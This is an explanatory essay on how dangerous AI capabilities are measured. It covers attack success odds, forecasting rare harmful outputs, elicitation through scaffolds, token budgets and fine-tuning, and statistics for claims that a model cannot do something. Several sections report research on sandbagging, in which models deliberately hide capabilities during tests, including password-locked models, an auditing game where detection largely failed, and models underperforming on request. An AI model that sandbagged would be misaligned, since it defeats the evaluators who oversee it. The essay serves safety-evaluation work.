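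### When a failure can end the attack

A failed attempt on a live network can alert the people defending it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a probability *d* of ending the attack for good. The attacker keeps trying until one of these happens, so his chance of eventually succeeding is:

p / (p + d(1 − p))

An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each attempt and no risk of detection will succeed if he can keep trying for long enough. If each failure has a 1% chance of ending the attack, his overall chance of success is about 50%. If each failure has a 10% chance of ending it, his overall chance falls to 9%, and if the first failure always ends it, his overall chance is 1%.

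Heelan thinks this problem affects breaking in, moving between machines, staying in the network and stealing data. An agent can't do all of its searching beforehand, and one wrong action may get it thrown out. Irregular makes a similar point about a state-backed group attacking one specific target. A failure could have political consequences or lead the defenders to permanently close the route it used. The group needs a high chance of success within a few attempts, so a low expected cost per success may not help it much.

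GPT-6 Astra's 52% success rate on Irregular's evasion challenges suggests that avoiding detection is still a real obstacle. An intruder who had to avoid detection at three separate points, with an independent 52% chance at each, would get through only 14% of the time.

An attacker can improve his odds by doing part of the work offline. In the invented payroll test, the model took over the wiki server in seven of ten attempts, then reached the database in two of those seven. An attacker who already had a working wiki exploit would skip the stage where three attempts failed. Based on those results, his chance of success on the live network would rise from 20% to about 29%, and perhaps higher because the model would have more of its budget left.

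He can also spread his attempts across many companies. If he gets one try at each of 1,000 companies and succeeds 1% of the time, he can expect about ten successes. Irregular considers expected cost most relevant for this kind of attacker. The calculation assumes that the 1% applies to each company and that getting caught at one doesn't warn the others.

### Forecasting rare behaviour at deployment scale

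Sometimes the attempts come from ordinary use, and a success can cause harm without anyone picking it out. Angell and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output on each. It would produce one harmful output a day on average, although about 37% of days would pass without any. A test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly find none. OpenAI tries to estimate such rates by simulating deployment, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this method also becomes less precise when the behaviour is rare enough.

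In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to extrapolate from a small test. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it will show the unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.1% will usually look safe if an evaluator tries it once, but the probability shows how close it is to causing a failure. The method uses the ten highest probabilities in the test to forecast the highest probabilities in a much larger set of queries.

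Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, among the riskiest queries, −log Q(n) roughly follows a power law. In this invented example, it shrinks by a third each time *n* grows tenfold:

| Share of queries at or above this level | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
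| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries would expect the riskiest one to produce a bad response about 1 time in 10,000. Among 100,000 queries in real use, the riskiest would produce one about 1 time in 60. If the model answered each of those 100,000 queries once, the chance of at least one bad response would be about 10%. But a person who found the riskiest query and sent it 100 times would have about an 81% chance of getting at least one.

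Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all such tests, which used different numbers of queries, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

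A factor of ten is already a wide margin, and the forecasts outside it were often much further off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. Since 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. Still, the results support using the method for a rough warning rather than a precise estimate of risk.

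Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate without repeated sampling. Measuring how often a model gives any harmful answer is more realistic but requires many more samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They then correct for the alteration by giving less weight to answers it made more likely, so an answer that became 100 times as likely counts as one-hundredth of an answer. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from just 500 samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one query may not hold for a slightly different one.

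Jones and colleagues' forecasts extend to at most a thousand times as many queries as the test contained, and they assume that real users will send the same kinds of queries. That assumption fails if an attacker learns from each refusal, or if the test missed a rare kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and tried to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested.

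Schwarzer and Niekum imagine a kind of prompt that occurs only once in a hundred million and makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would have about a 1% chance of including one, while a deployment with ten billion would include about a hundred. If the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts reveals little about how it responds to these rare ones, no method of extrapolating from ordinary prompts can predict the failures.

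## How much help the model needed

Besides allowing extra attempts, evaluators can help a model succeed by improving the prompt, adding tools, raising the token budget, removing the model's refusals, training it further or having a person guide it. A capable model that gets too little help fails and looks safe, while an evaluator who gives too much may do the hard part herself and attribute the success to the model.

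### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

A better prompt can raise a model's score just by making the task clear, while tools and a good scaffold let the model test its ideas. Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, made an early measurement of how much these help.

In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, which included tests on small programs with memory flaws. In the buffer overflow tests, a model had to write an input that overran a block of memory and made the program print a score it couldn't print in normal use. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 5%, and Meta's researchers concluded that models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence yet. But the model had to give a single answer immediately after reading the source code, without reasoning in writing or running the program.

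Glazunov and Brand (2024) thought this was unrealistically hard. They built Naptime, a scaffold with a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger that shows what the program does with a given input, and an automatic check on each answer. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71%, and to 100% with ten attempts.

Repeated attempts alone would have achieved far less. When Glazunov and Brand reran the original test, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2% with one attempt and 20% with twenty. Those points came from partial solutions, which earned half marks and which a model could find by producing an input of about the right length.

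The same tools hardly helped the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 4% with one attempt. This suggests that Naptime didn't contain the solution, since a scaffold that did the hard part should have helped both models. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the prompt never mentioned that the task involved exploiting a flaw. Adding a sentence saying so raised the score of another small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 26% to as much as 72% with twenty attempts. Glazunov and Brand expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to benefit too.

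Some of the apparent gain from a scaffold can come from better scoring. In a second group of tests, models had to crash a program by corrupting its memory. GPT-4 Turbo's score with one attempt rose from 16% to 36% under Naptime, but it reached 32% in the original set-up once Glazunov and Brand added a tool that reliably detects memory errors. The other tools therefore added only about four points with one attempt, though they added much more with twenty.

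### Larger token budgets

A larger token budget gives a model more time to explore, notice its mistakes and recover. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. If each doubling added five points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would add about 22, and the next five points would require another 50 million tokens.

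About 8% of the tasks were solved only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the larger budget cost around $10 on average and always less than $60, so the price would deter few attackers.

A low token cap is especially misleading on long tasks, because tasks that take people longer also tend to take models more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would probably have recorded no successes, however many attempts she made. When the budget was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber tasks that the leading models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours of expert work to 14.

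AISI judged that performance on its cyber ranges would probably still improve beyond 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* measured the average number of steps that five models completed on one range, The Last Ones. By this measure, three were still improving at 100 million tokens, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one.

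Using extra tokens to make a weak model perform like a strong one also takes a lot of compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, finds that performance eventually levels off and that models trained with more compute score higher at any token budget. A developer who cut training compute by a factor of ten would need roughly 25 times as much compute during use to make up for it.

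*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* also compared larger budgets with another form of help, letting a model submit more than one answer within an attempt. It tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The table gives the average gains, in percentage points, from raising the budget above the usual published level and from allowing repeated submissions. The two gains overlap, so they can't be added.

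| Benchmark | Larger budget | Repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.3 | 14.2 |

An evaluator who tried only larger budgets would have concluded that models could hardly do better on the last three benchmarks. Larger budgets produced small gains on the two software benchmarks partly because the published budgets were already large.

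In half of the runs, the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A person with a real question has no such feedback, so the higher figure overstates the model's usefulness, except in fields such as hacking, where an attacker can check the results.

### Models that refuse to answer

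Refusals can hide a model's ability to answer, so OpenAI reports two scores for some of its biology tests. One counts refusals as failures and the other as successes. The second is deliberately generous, since it assumes that the model could have correctly answered every question it refused.

These are GPT-6 Astra's results on four tests of laboratory knowledge, with the expert score that OpenAI uses as a rough threshold for concern:

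| Test | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The scoring rule changes the outcome only on the tacit knowledge test. That test has 60 questions, so the two scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, and 6 wrong answers. Astra would reach the threshold if it could correctly answer 10 of those 16 questions. Leaving out all 16, as SecureBio does with refusals in its own tests, would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. That estimate assumes the refused questions are no harder for the model than the others.

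Counting refusals as successes makes it harder to compare models, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in the adjusted scores to safety training.

A better solution is to test a helpful-only version, which the developer has trained not to refuse. OpenAI does this for its tests of more advanced biological design. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35. On predicting which coronaviruses would enter which animals' cells, they scored 0.42 and 0.45. Both versions were well below OpenAI's thresholds of 0.60 and 0.75, so refusals probably didn't cause the low scores. The checklist *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers share at least a helpful-only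 version with outside evaluators.

### METR's procedure for sorting failures

Refusals are one of several kinds of failure that are weak evidence about what a model can do. METR (2024) published guidelines for finding and fixing such failures without tailoring the model to the test. The evaluator finds and fixes them on one set of tasks, the development set, and keeps a separate set for the final test.

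She starts with basic improvements, such as training the model to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it the best scaffold available. Then she reads its failed attempts on the development set and sorts the causes into three groups:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal, or a model that gives up with most of its budget left.
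- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a difficult technical idea or lose track of information from earlier in the attempt.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks but may hurt on others. A model that checks every step might run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes elsewhere.

The evaluator fixes all the spurious failures and tries to reduce the rest through training or a better scaffold. She can stop when she has dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing.

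She then runs the model on the test set. If a spurious failure appears, she can fix it and rerun the task, correct it and let the model continue, or count the attempt as a success. She counts real failures as failures. She can correct tradeoffs during the test or rely on the fixes she made earlier.

In the invented payroll test, the model gave up on one attempt after trying a single attack on the wiki. METR would call that a spurious failure. Counting it as a success would raise the result from 2 in 10 to 3 in 10, which seems generous when only two of the other nine attempts succeeded, so rerunning it would be fairer. The two attempts in which the model kept trying but couldn't break in look more like real failures.

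The five attempts that ran out of budget are harder to classify. If the evaluator meant to allow 100 million tokens and typed 10 million by mistake, the limit is a bug. If she chose 10 million to match what a particular attacker could afford, the failures are evidence of what that attacker could do. METR's example protocol recommends a budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. The Last Ones takes an expert about 20 hours, so at $100 an hour the budget would need to be at least $4,000.

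METR suggests some signs that a failure is spurious: an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could spot and correct it, and it recurs in the same direction, as when a model always underestimates how hard tasks are. A failure caused by missing knowledge can also be spurious if one piece of general text added to every prompt would supply that knowledge, but not if the text is a hint that helps with only one task.

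The separate test set guards against overfitting, in which the evaluator improves the scaffold in ways that help only on the tasks she has studied. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set is a warning sign of this. The evaluator can also misuse the categories, for example by labeling inconvenient successes spurious. METR therefore recommends changing and rerunning a successful task only if its code has a clear bug or if people now find it significantly easier than they did originally.

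METR described the guidelines as informed guesses. It hadn't yet run a full evaluation with them or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as expected. Some examples are dated, but separating development tasks from test tasks is still useful because it shows whether an improvement carries over to new problems.

### Fine-tuning and hidden capabilities

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on examples of the task. It can bring out skills that prompting doesn't. But when a model improves after fine-tuning, an evaluator can't easily tell whether it already had the skill or learned it from the training. Researchers get around this by hiding a skill they know a model has, then trying to recover it.

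In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model. For example, a model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) wrote code as badly as a model with one billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password, and compared the result with the model's performance when it had the password.

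On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one group of problems also unlocked other groups, even ones the researchers had locked with a different password.

When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but didn't regain its full ability, no matter how many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the good ones. This usually recovered most of the performance, provided that the model started with reasonably good examples, because training can't reward good answers that the model never produces.

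*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more difficult test, in which researchers were split into two teams. One team prepared two models that sandbagged, meaning they hid a capability during a test, and three ordinary ones. All five had odd habits meant to confuse the other team, which had to work out which models were sandbagging.

The second team used prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, and classified only one of the five models correctly. It wrongly labelled all three ordinary models as sandbaggers and missed one of the actual sandbaggers. When the rules also allowed training, it got two right, which is still fewer than guessing would get on average.

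Training was much better at restoring performance than at identifying the sandbaggers. One correct example of the test task brought both sandbaggers back to full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model is can use the higher score either way. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tries to reduce such false alarms by altering only selected attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between places in a text. It reports that this can reveal hidden capabilities with little effect on accuracy when a model is answering honestly.

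Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities for reasons of their own. Both of their sandbagging models came from the same original model, and the tests had clear right answers. Neither training on other tasks nor training the models to stop refusing worked. The successful method therefore needs at least one correct example of the kind of task being tested. Evaluators can write one for a familiar hacking exercise, but perhaps not for an attack that no human expert knows how to carry out.

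Some current models can at least underperform on request. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%.

### When help supplies the capability

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to perform well, and that a prompt isn't reasonable if it effectively provides the capability. In their example of translating single French words into English, the prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary, because the model would then only have to look the words up.

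Most help is less clear-cut than a dictionary. Suppose the prompt for the payroll task says that a file on the wiki server contains the database password. The model still has to break into the server, so a success shows that it can do that, but not that it would have thought to look for a password. In five attempts in the original test, the model took over the server but failed to find the file in time, so this hint would remove the step where it failed most often.

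An evaluator can find out how much a hint matters by running the task with and without it, then giving the same hint to a weaker model. If both models succeed nearly every time with the hint, it probably removed most of the difficulty. If only the stronger model succeeds, the rest of the task still requires considerable skill.

A success that depends on a hint can still matter. A skilled attacker may already know what the hint reveals, such as where companies tend to leave passwords, and could have the model do the rest. The evaluator can then say that the model helps someone with that knowledge, but not that it would let a beginner carry out the attack.

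Fine-tuning on near-copies of a task raises a similar problem. If a model is trained on 500 simulated haulage companies, all with the same flaw in the wiki and the password in the same folder, and then breaks into the 501st, it may only have memorised a routine. To check, the evaluator should change the flaw and move the password. A model that has learned something general about attacking networks should still do better than it did before the training.

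One example of a coding problem can't contain the solutions to thousands of others. If a model improves on all of them after seeing that example, the model must already have had most of the skill. This argument weakens as the training set grows and comes to resemble the test.

Fine-tuning can be relevant to danger even when it teaches the model a new skill, because anyone who can download a model can train it further. If 500 examples are cheap to make, the threat model should include an attacker who makes them. The claim should then be that someone can give the model this capability at a certain cost.

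### Letting an expert choose each step

A person can help a model a great deal without telling it anything, just by choosing among its suggestions. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and the model proposes a good next step 30% of the time. Working alone, it would finish about once in 29 billion attempts. If an expert saw ten proposals at each step and always picked a good one when there was one, the model would finish about 56% of the time. The expert would be doing nearly all the work of telling good ideas from bad ones, even without writing a single command.

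In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much of this kind of help a model needed to finish a task. They hoped to use that measurement to estimate how close the model was to succeeding alone, even when its success rate was too low to measure with ordinary attempts.

In their method, expert best-of-n, the model produces *n* possible continuations at each step. The evaluator removes duplicates and sorts the rest from most to least probable according to the model. An expert reads down the list and picks the first one he expects to make progress. Picking number *i* counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Picking the first option counts as 1 bit, and picking the third counts as about 3.6.

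Each bit of help halves the estimated chance that the model would succeed by itself. The estimate for the whole task is therefore the product of 1/(i(i + 1)) over all the steps. If the expert picks options 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a five-step task, the estimate is:

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/576, or about 0.17%

The estimate is flawed because it counts one bit of help even when the model's first choice is right. A model that always ranks the right action first on a ten-step task gets an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024, though it might succeed every time without help. Adding a trivial final step, such as printing "hello world", halves the estimate but leaves the real success rate almost unchanged. An easy task with many steps can therefore get the same estimate as a hard task with few, so no formula could reliably convert bits of help into success rates.

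Later critics tried the method on ten small tasks and compared its estimates with the results of 100 ordinary attempts at each. The estimates had little relation to the model's actual success rates. On a task analysing food sales, the model succeeded 73% of the time, but the method's estimate was 5.5%. On a task that only required repeatedly doubling a number, the model succeeded 96% of the time, and the estimate was 0.4%.

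The critics proposed asking the expert how many of the ten continuations would make progress, and treating that share as the success rate for the step. This method gave 70% for the food sales task and 98% for the doubling task. It was much less accurate on a task about quantities of freon gas, where it gave 24% and the true rate was 58%. It also wrongly assumes that a continuation the expert rejects can never lead to success, even for models that notice and correct their own mistakes. Both methods depend on the expert, so two experts may get different results from the same model.

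Evaluators can also limit human help so strictly that they hardly need to measure it. In OpenAI's browser test, the experts could not give GPT-6 Astra any ideas, and the model broke into the test build after 29 hours. The experts then asked it to adapt the exploit to the official release, without telling it how, and it did so in another 12 hours.

### What a report should say about effort

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that if a claim about a model leaves out the elicitation, it is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites METR's work on certain agent tasks, where differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions.

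When a model succeeds, readers need to know about any help it had that a real attacker might lack. The evaluator should include the prompt and any hints, describe the tools and any feedback on wrong answers, and say when people intervened and what they told the model. If she fine-tuned the model, she should say how many examples she used and how closely they resembled the test.

The limits matter more when the model fails. AISI and Irregular ask evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, time and cost. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends reporting results over a range of budgets, so readers can see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. The report should also say whether the model could refuse, how the evaluator scored refusals, and how much work the evaluator put into improving the set-up.

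METR asks evaluators to explain why each imperfect attempt on the test set fell short and to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, a second team would then try to do so.

The evaluator of the payroll task could write that the model stole the data in 2 of 10 attempts, with ten million tokens per attempt, a basic scaffold, no hints, no fine-tuning and no human guidance. She should add that five of the eight failures ended at the token limit after the model had taken over the wiki server. A reader would then know that the most useful next test is the same task with more tokens per attempt.

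## Why it is harder to show that a model cannot do something

If the model in the payroll test had failed all ten attempts, the evaluator could have reported that the model didn't steal the data, but couldn't have concluded that it was unable to. One genuine success shows that an attempt can succeed, and later failures don't change that. Saying that a model can't do a task means that no attempt would succeed under any realistic conditions. Those conditions include prompts, scaffolds and budgets that nobody has tried, so failures alone can't prove that the model is incapable.

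The claim that a language model cannot do something is almost always false if taken literally. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, point out that a model that samples its text gives every possible output some probability above zero, so in theory it could eventually produce any answer. They therefore count a model as able to answer a question only if its success rate on that question exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%.

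To be plausible, a claim that a model cannot do something needs to specify a success rate and the conditions it applies to, such as "with this scaffold and ten million tokens, the model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts". More attempts under those conditions can help establish the rate, but they can't show how often the model would succeed under different ones.

### Lower bounds without upper bounds

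Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A success shows that the model can do at least that much. Their argument against upper bounds goes roughly like this:

1. An evaluation shows only how a model behaves with the elicitation that the evaluators used.
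2. Different elicitation can turn failures into successes, as Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo. Further training or a new way of interacting with the model could do the same.
3. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether evaluators have found the best elicitation.
4. Models can learn during an attempt from the text in front of them. A model that narrowly fails every part of an attack might therefore pick up what it lacks while carrying the attack out.
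5. So a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks the capability.

Plenty of evidence supports the second premise. The third is also true, but the conclusion follows only if there is a fair chance that some untried elicitation method would work, and that chance varies between models. Naptime's tools greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's score but hardly changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The fourth premise is much weaker when a model is nowhere near succeeding. The words "on its own" allow for this, because a failure can be strong evidence when evaluators also know how far the model fell short and how much help it had.

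*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) builds the same idea into a mathematical model in which tests estimate a lower bound on what the leading AI systems can do. It recommends dividing effort between tests for more severe capabilities and tests close to the current estimate, so that the estimate keeps up with steady progress and can only fall behind by a limited amount.

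### What a run of failures shows about the success rate

If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound for *p* |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
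| 29,956 | 0.01% |

With more than about thirty attempts, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. Kim and colleagues used 256 attempts per question, so when a model failed every attempt at a question, they could conclude only that its success rate on that question was below about 1.2%.

A model that succeeds one time in four can still fail ten times in a row. Kimi K3 solved The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, there was a 35% chance that all ten attempts would fail, and the institutes would then have reported that it couldn't complete the range.

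After 299 failures, the model's success rate could still be as high as 1%. Even that may be too high, since a 1% rate was enough for the criminal who paid $1 per attempt for his wiki exploit.

Few evaluators could run 299 attempts at a long task. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy had a median length of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. At those medians, 299 attempts would take about 4,600 hours and cost about $50,000. AISI had the model for four days, so it would have needed to keep 48 runs going at once. Failed attempts often last longer than successful ones, which would raise both the time and the cost.

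### Testing a negative claim

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a model cannot do something as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator first chooses a threshold, the lowest success rate she would consider unsafe. She then assumes that the model's success rate is at least that high and checks whether it succeeded too rarely in testing to fit that assumption.

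To show that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, with the usual 5% chance of error, an evaluator needs 299 attempts without a success. If she wants the test to allow one success, she has to plan for 473 attempts.

A test also needs power, which here means a good chance of clearing a model whose success rate is below the threshold. A model with a success rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of failing all 299 attempts. At 0.5%, which is still below the threshold, the chance is only 22%.

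Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered for the thresholds their policy claims implied. In the extreme case, a test is so small that no result could support the claim. For example, ten failures in ten attempts can't show that a model's success rate is below 25%, let alone below 1%.

The paper also proposes a sequential test, which can stop early. After each attempt, the evaluator calculates how probable the results so far would be at a safe rate and at the threshold. She stops when the ratio of the first probability to the second is high enough to clear the model or low enough to give up on clearing it. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average. The evaluator sets the stopping rule in advance and accounts for it in the calculation, unlike someone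 who stops at the first success and reports the observed rate.

Suppose the safe rate is 0.1% and the threshold is 1%. Each failure raises the likelihood ratio in favor of the safe rate by about 0.9%, and each success cuts it to a tenth. A sequential test about as powerful as the 473-attempt test could clear the model after around 320 straight failures. No stopping rule can clear it in fewer than 299 attempts, because a model with a 1% success rate has more than a 5% chance of failing every attempt in a shorter run.

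Testing more capabilities raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. If an evaluator tests 20 capabilities and the model is exactly at the threshold on each, she will wrongly clear about one on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% chance of error by 20, which raises the number of consecutive model failures she needs for each capability from 299 to 597. The Simes correction, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive, ranks the results and is usually less strict.

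A developer who claims only that the model has none of the 20 capabilities doesn't need to correct for running multiple tests. That claim is wrong if the model has even one of them, and the test for that capability would wrongly clear the model at most 5% of the time.

All these calculations assume independent attempts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) points out that safety benchmarks often contain groups of similar prompts, which a model tends to answer in the same way. If 520 prompts come in groups of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide only about as much evidence as 153 independent prompts. The upper bound after a perfect score then rises from 0.57% to about 1.9%, though Kaur regards this correction as an approximation.

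Kaur counts a hundred prompts as one trial when an expert bases each prompt on the response to the last. Readers often can't make these adjustments themselves. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials.

### What more attempts cannot fix

A thousand failures with a budget of ten million tokens would lower the upper bound on a model's success rate to 0.3%, but only for that budget. Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in three of ten attempts with 100 million tokens, but it would probably have failed all thousand attempts with ten million.

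Evaluators can partly check their elicitation with a positive control, a model that they know has the capability. If the control also fails the payroll task, the set-up is probably at fault. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models could serve as controls, since the researchers know what each model can do when given the password.

Kaur shows how to weigh a failure with such a control. Suppose a red-teaming campaign elicits the dangerous output from 90% of high-risk models and 10% of acceptable-risk models. One unsuccessful campaign then multiplies by nine the odds that the model's risk is acceptable. If the figures are 90% and 85%, it multiplies them by only 1.5. A control can still mislead if the model under test needs a different kind of help.

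Better tools may also arrive after the test. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggests adding a buffer for this. Its example allows for a year of expected improvements in scaffolds and prompting, plus the gains from substantial further training. Once improvements have used up the buffer, the developer has to make its safety case again. But a sudden gain can exceed the forecast, and a developer can't withdraw copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

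The test task may also be a poor substitute for the real one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a model can help an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. More questions would measure exam performance more precisely, but would not show how closely exam performance tracks success in a laboratory.

The payroll task has a similar gap. A thief could get into a real company by persuading an employee to hand over her password, but the simulated network has no employees. Even if the model failed the task ten thousand times, we still wouldn't know whether it could write a persuasive email.

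A model may also underperform on purpose, in which case repeating the same test would only reproduce the misleading result. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues more broadly that behavioural tests can't verify some of the properties that AI regulations require, such as a limit on catastrophic capability, because the tests reveal only a model's outputs.

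### Successes need assumptions too

Claims that a model can do something also go beyond the test results. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) argues that interpreting any score, high or low, requires a theory of capability.

Barnett and Thiergart write that completing a task "conclusively establishes" the capability, which is too strong unless someone has ruled out cheating and faults in the test. They also accept that it is unclear how far a capability carries over to other contexts. The asymmetry between success and failure is therefore clearest for narrow claims. One checked success proves that a model can take over a particular simulated network, but no number of failures would prove that it can't. How much either result shows about whether criminals could use the model against well-defended companies depends on how well the test represents those companies.

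Kaur argues that finding no harmful answers can be stronger evidence than finding one. In one example, an evaluator wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% or 0.5% of prompts. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the result favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If they produce exactly one, the result still favours the lower rate, but only by about 7 to 1.

This example is less surprising than it sounds, because a model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts. A single harmful answer therefore favours the lower rate, just as none would. The comparison is fairer when the two possible rates are 0.2% and 0.1%. By Kaur's formulas, getting no harmful answers then favours the lower rate by about 1.7 to 1, while getting one favours the higher rate by about 1.2 to 1. The clean result is the stronger evidence, though neither is strong. When harmful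 answers are rarer than this, a single one carries more weight.

These comparisons concern how often a model does something. Kaur treats whether the model can do it at all as a separate question. On that question, a harmful output that evaluators can reproduce is strong evidence of the capability, while a benchmark run with no harmful outputs is almost no evidence against it.

### Easier tasks and margins of safety

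A failure is much more informative when the task is easy, for example because the model was given hints that would have made a success less impressive. If the payroll evaluator tells the model which flaw the wiki has and how to exploit it, and the model still can't break in, it is unlikely to manage without those instructions.

*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to justifying the safety of advanced AI systems, recommends testing models on the parts of a dangerous task and on easier versions of it. The gap between the hardest version a model can complete and the real task is its margin of safety. The guide gives GPT-2, an early language model, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It warns that developers need a large margin, because people may improve a model's scaffold after release.

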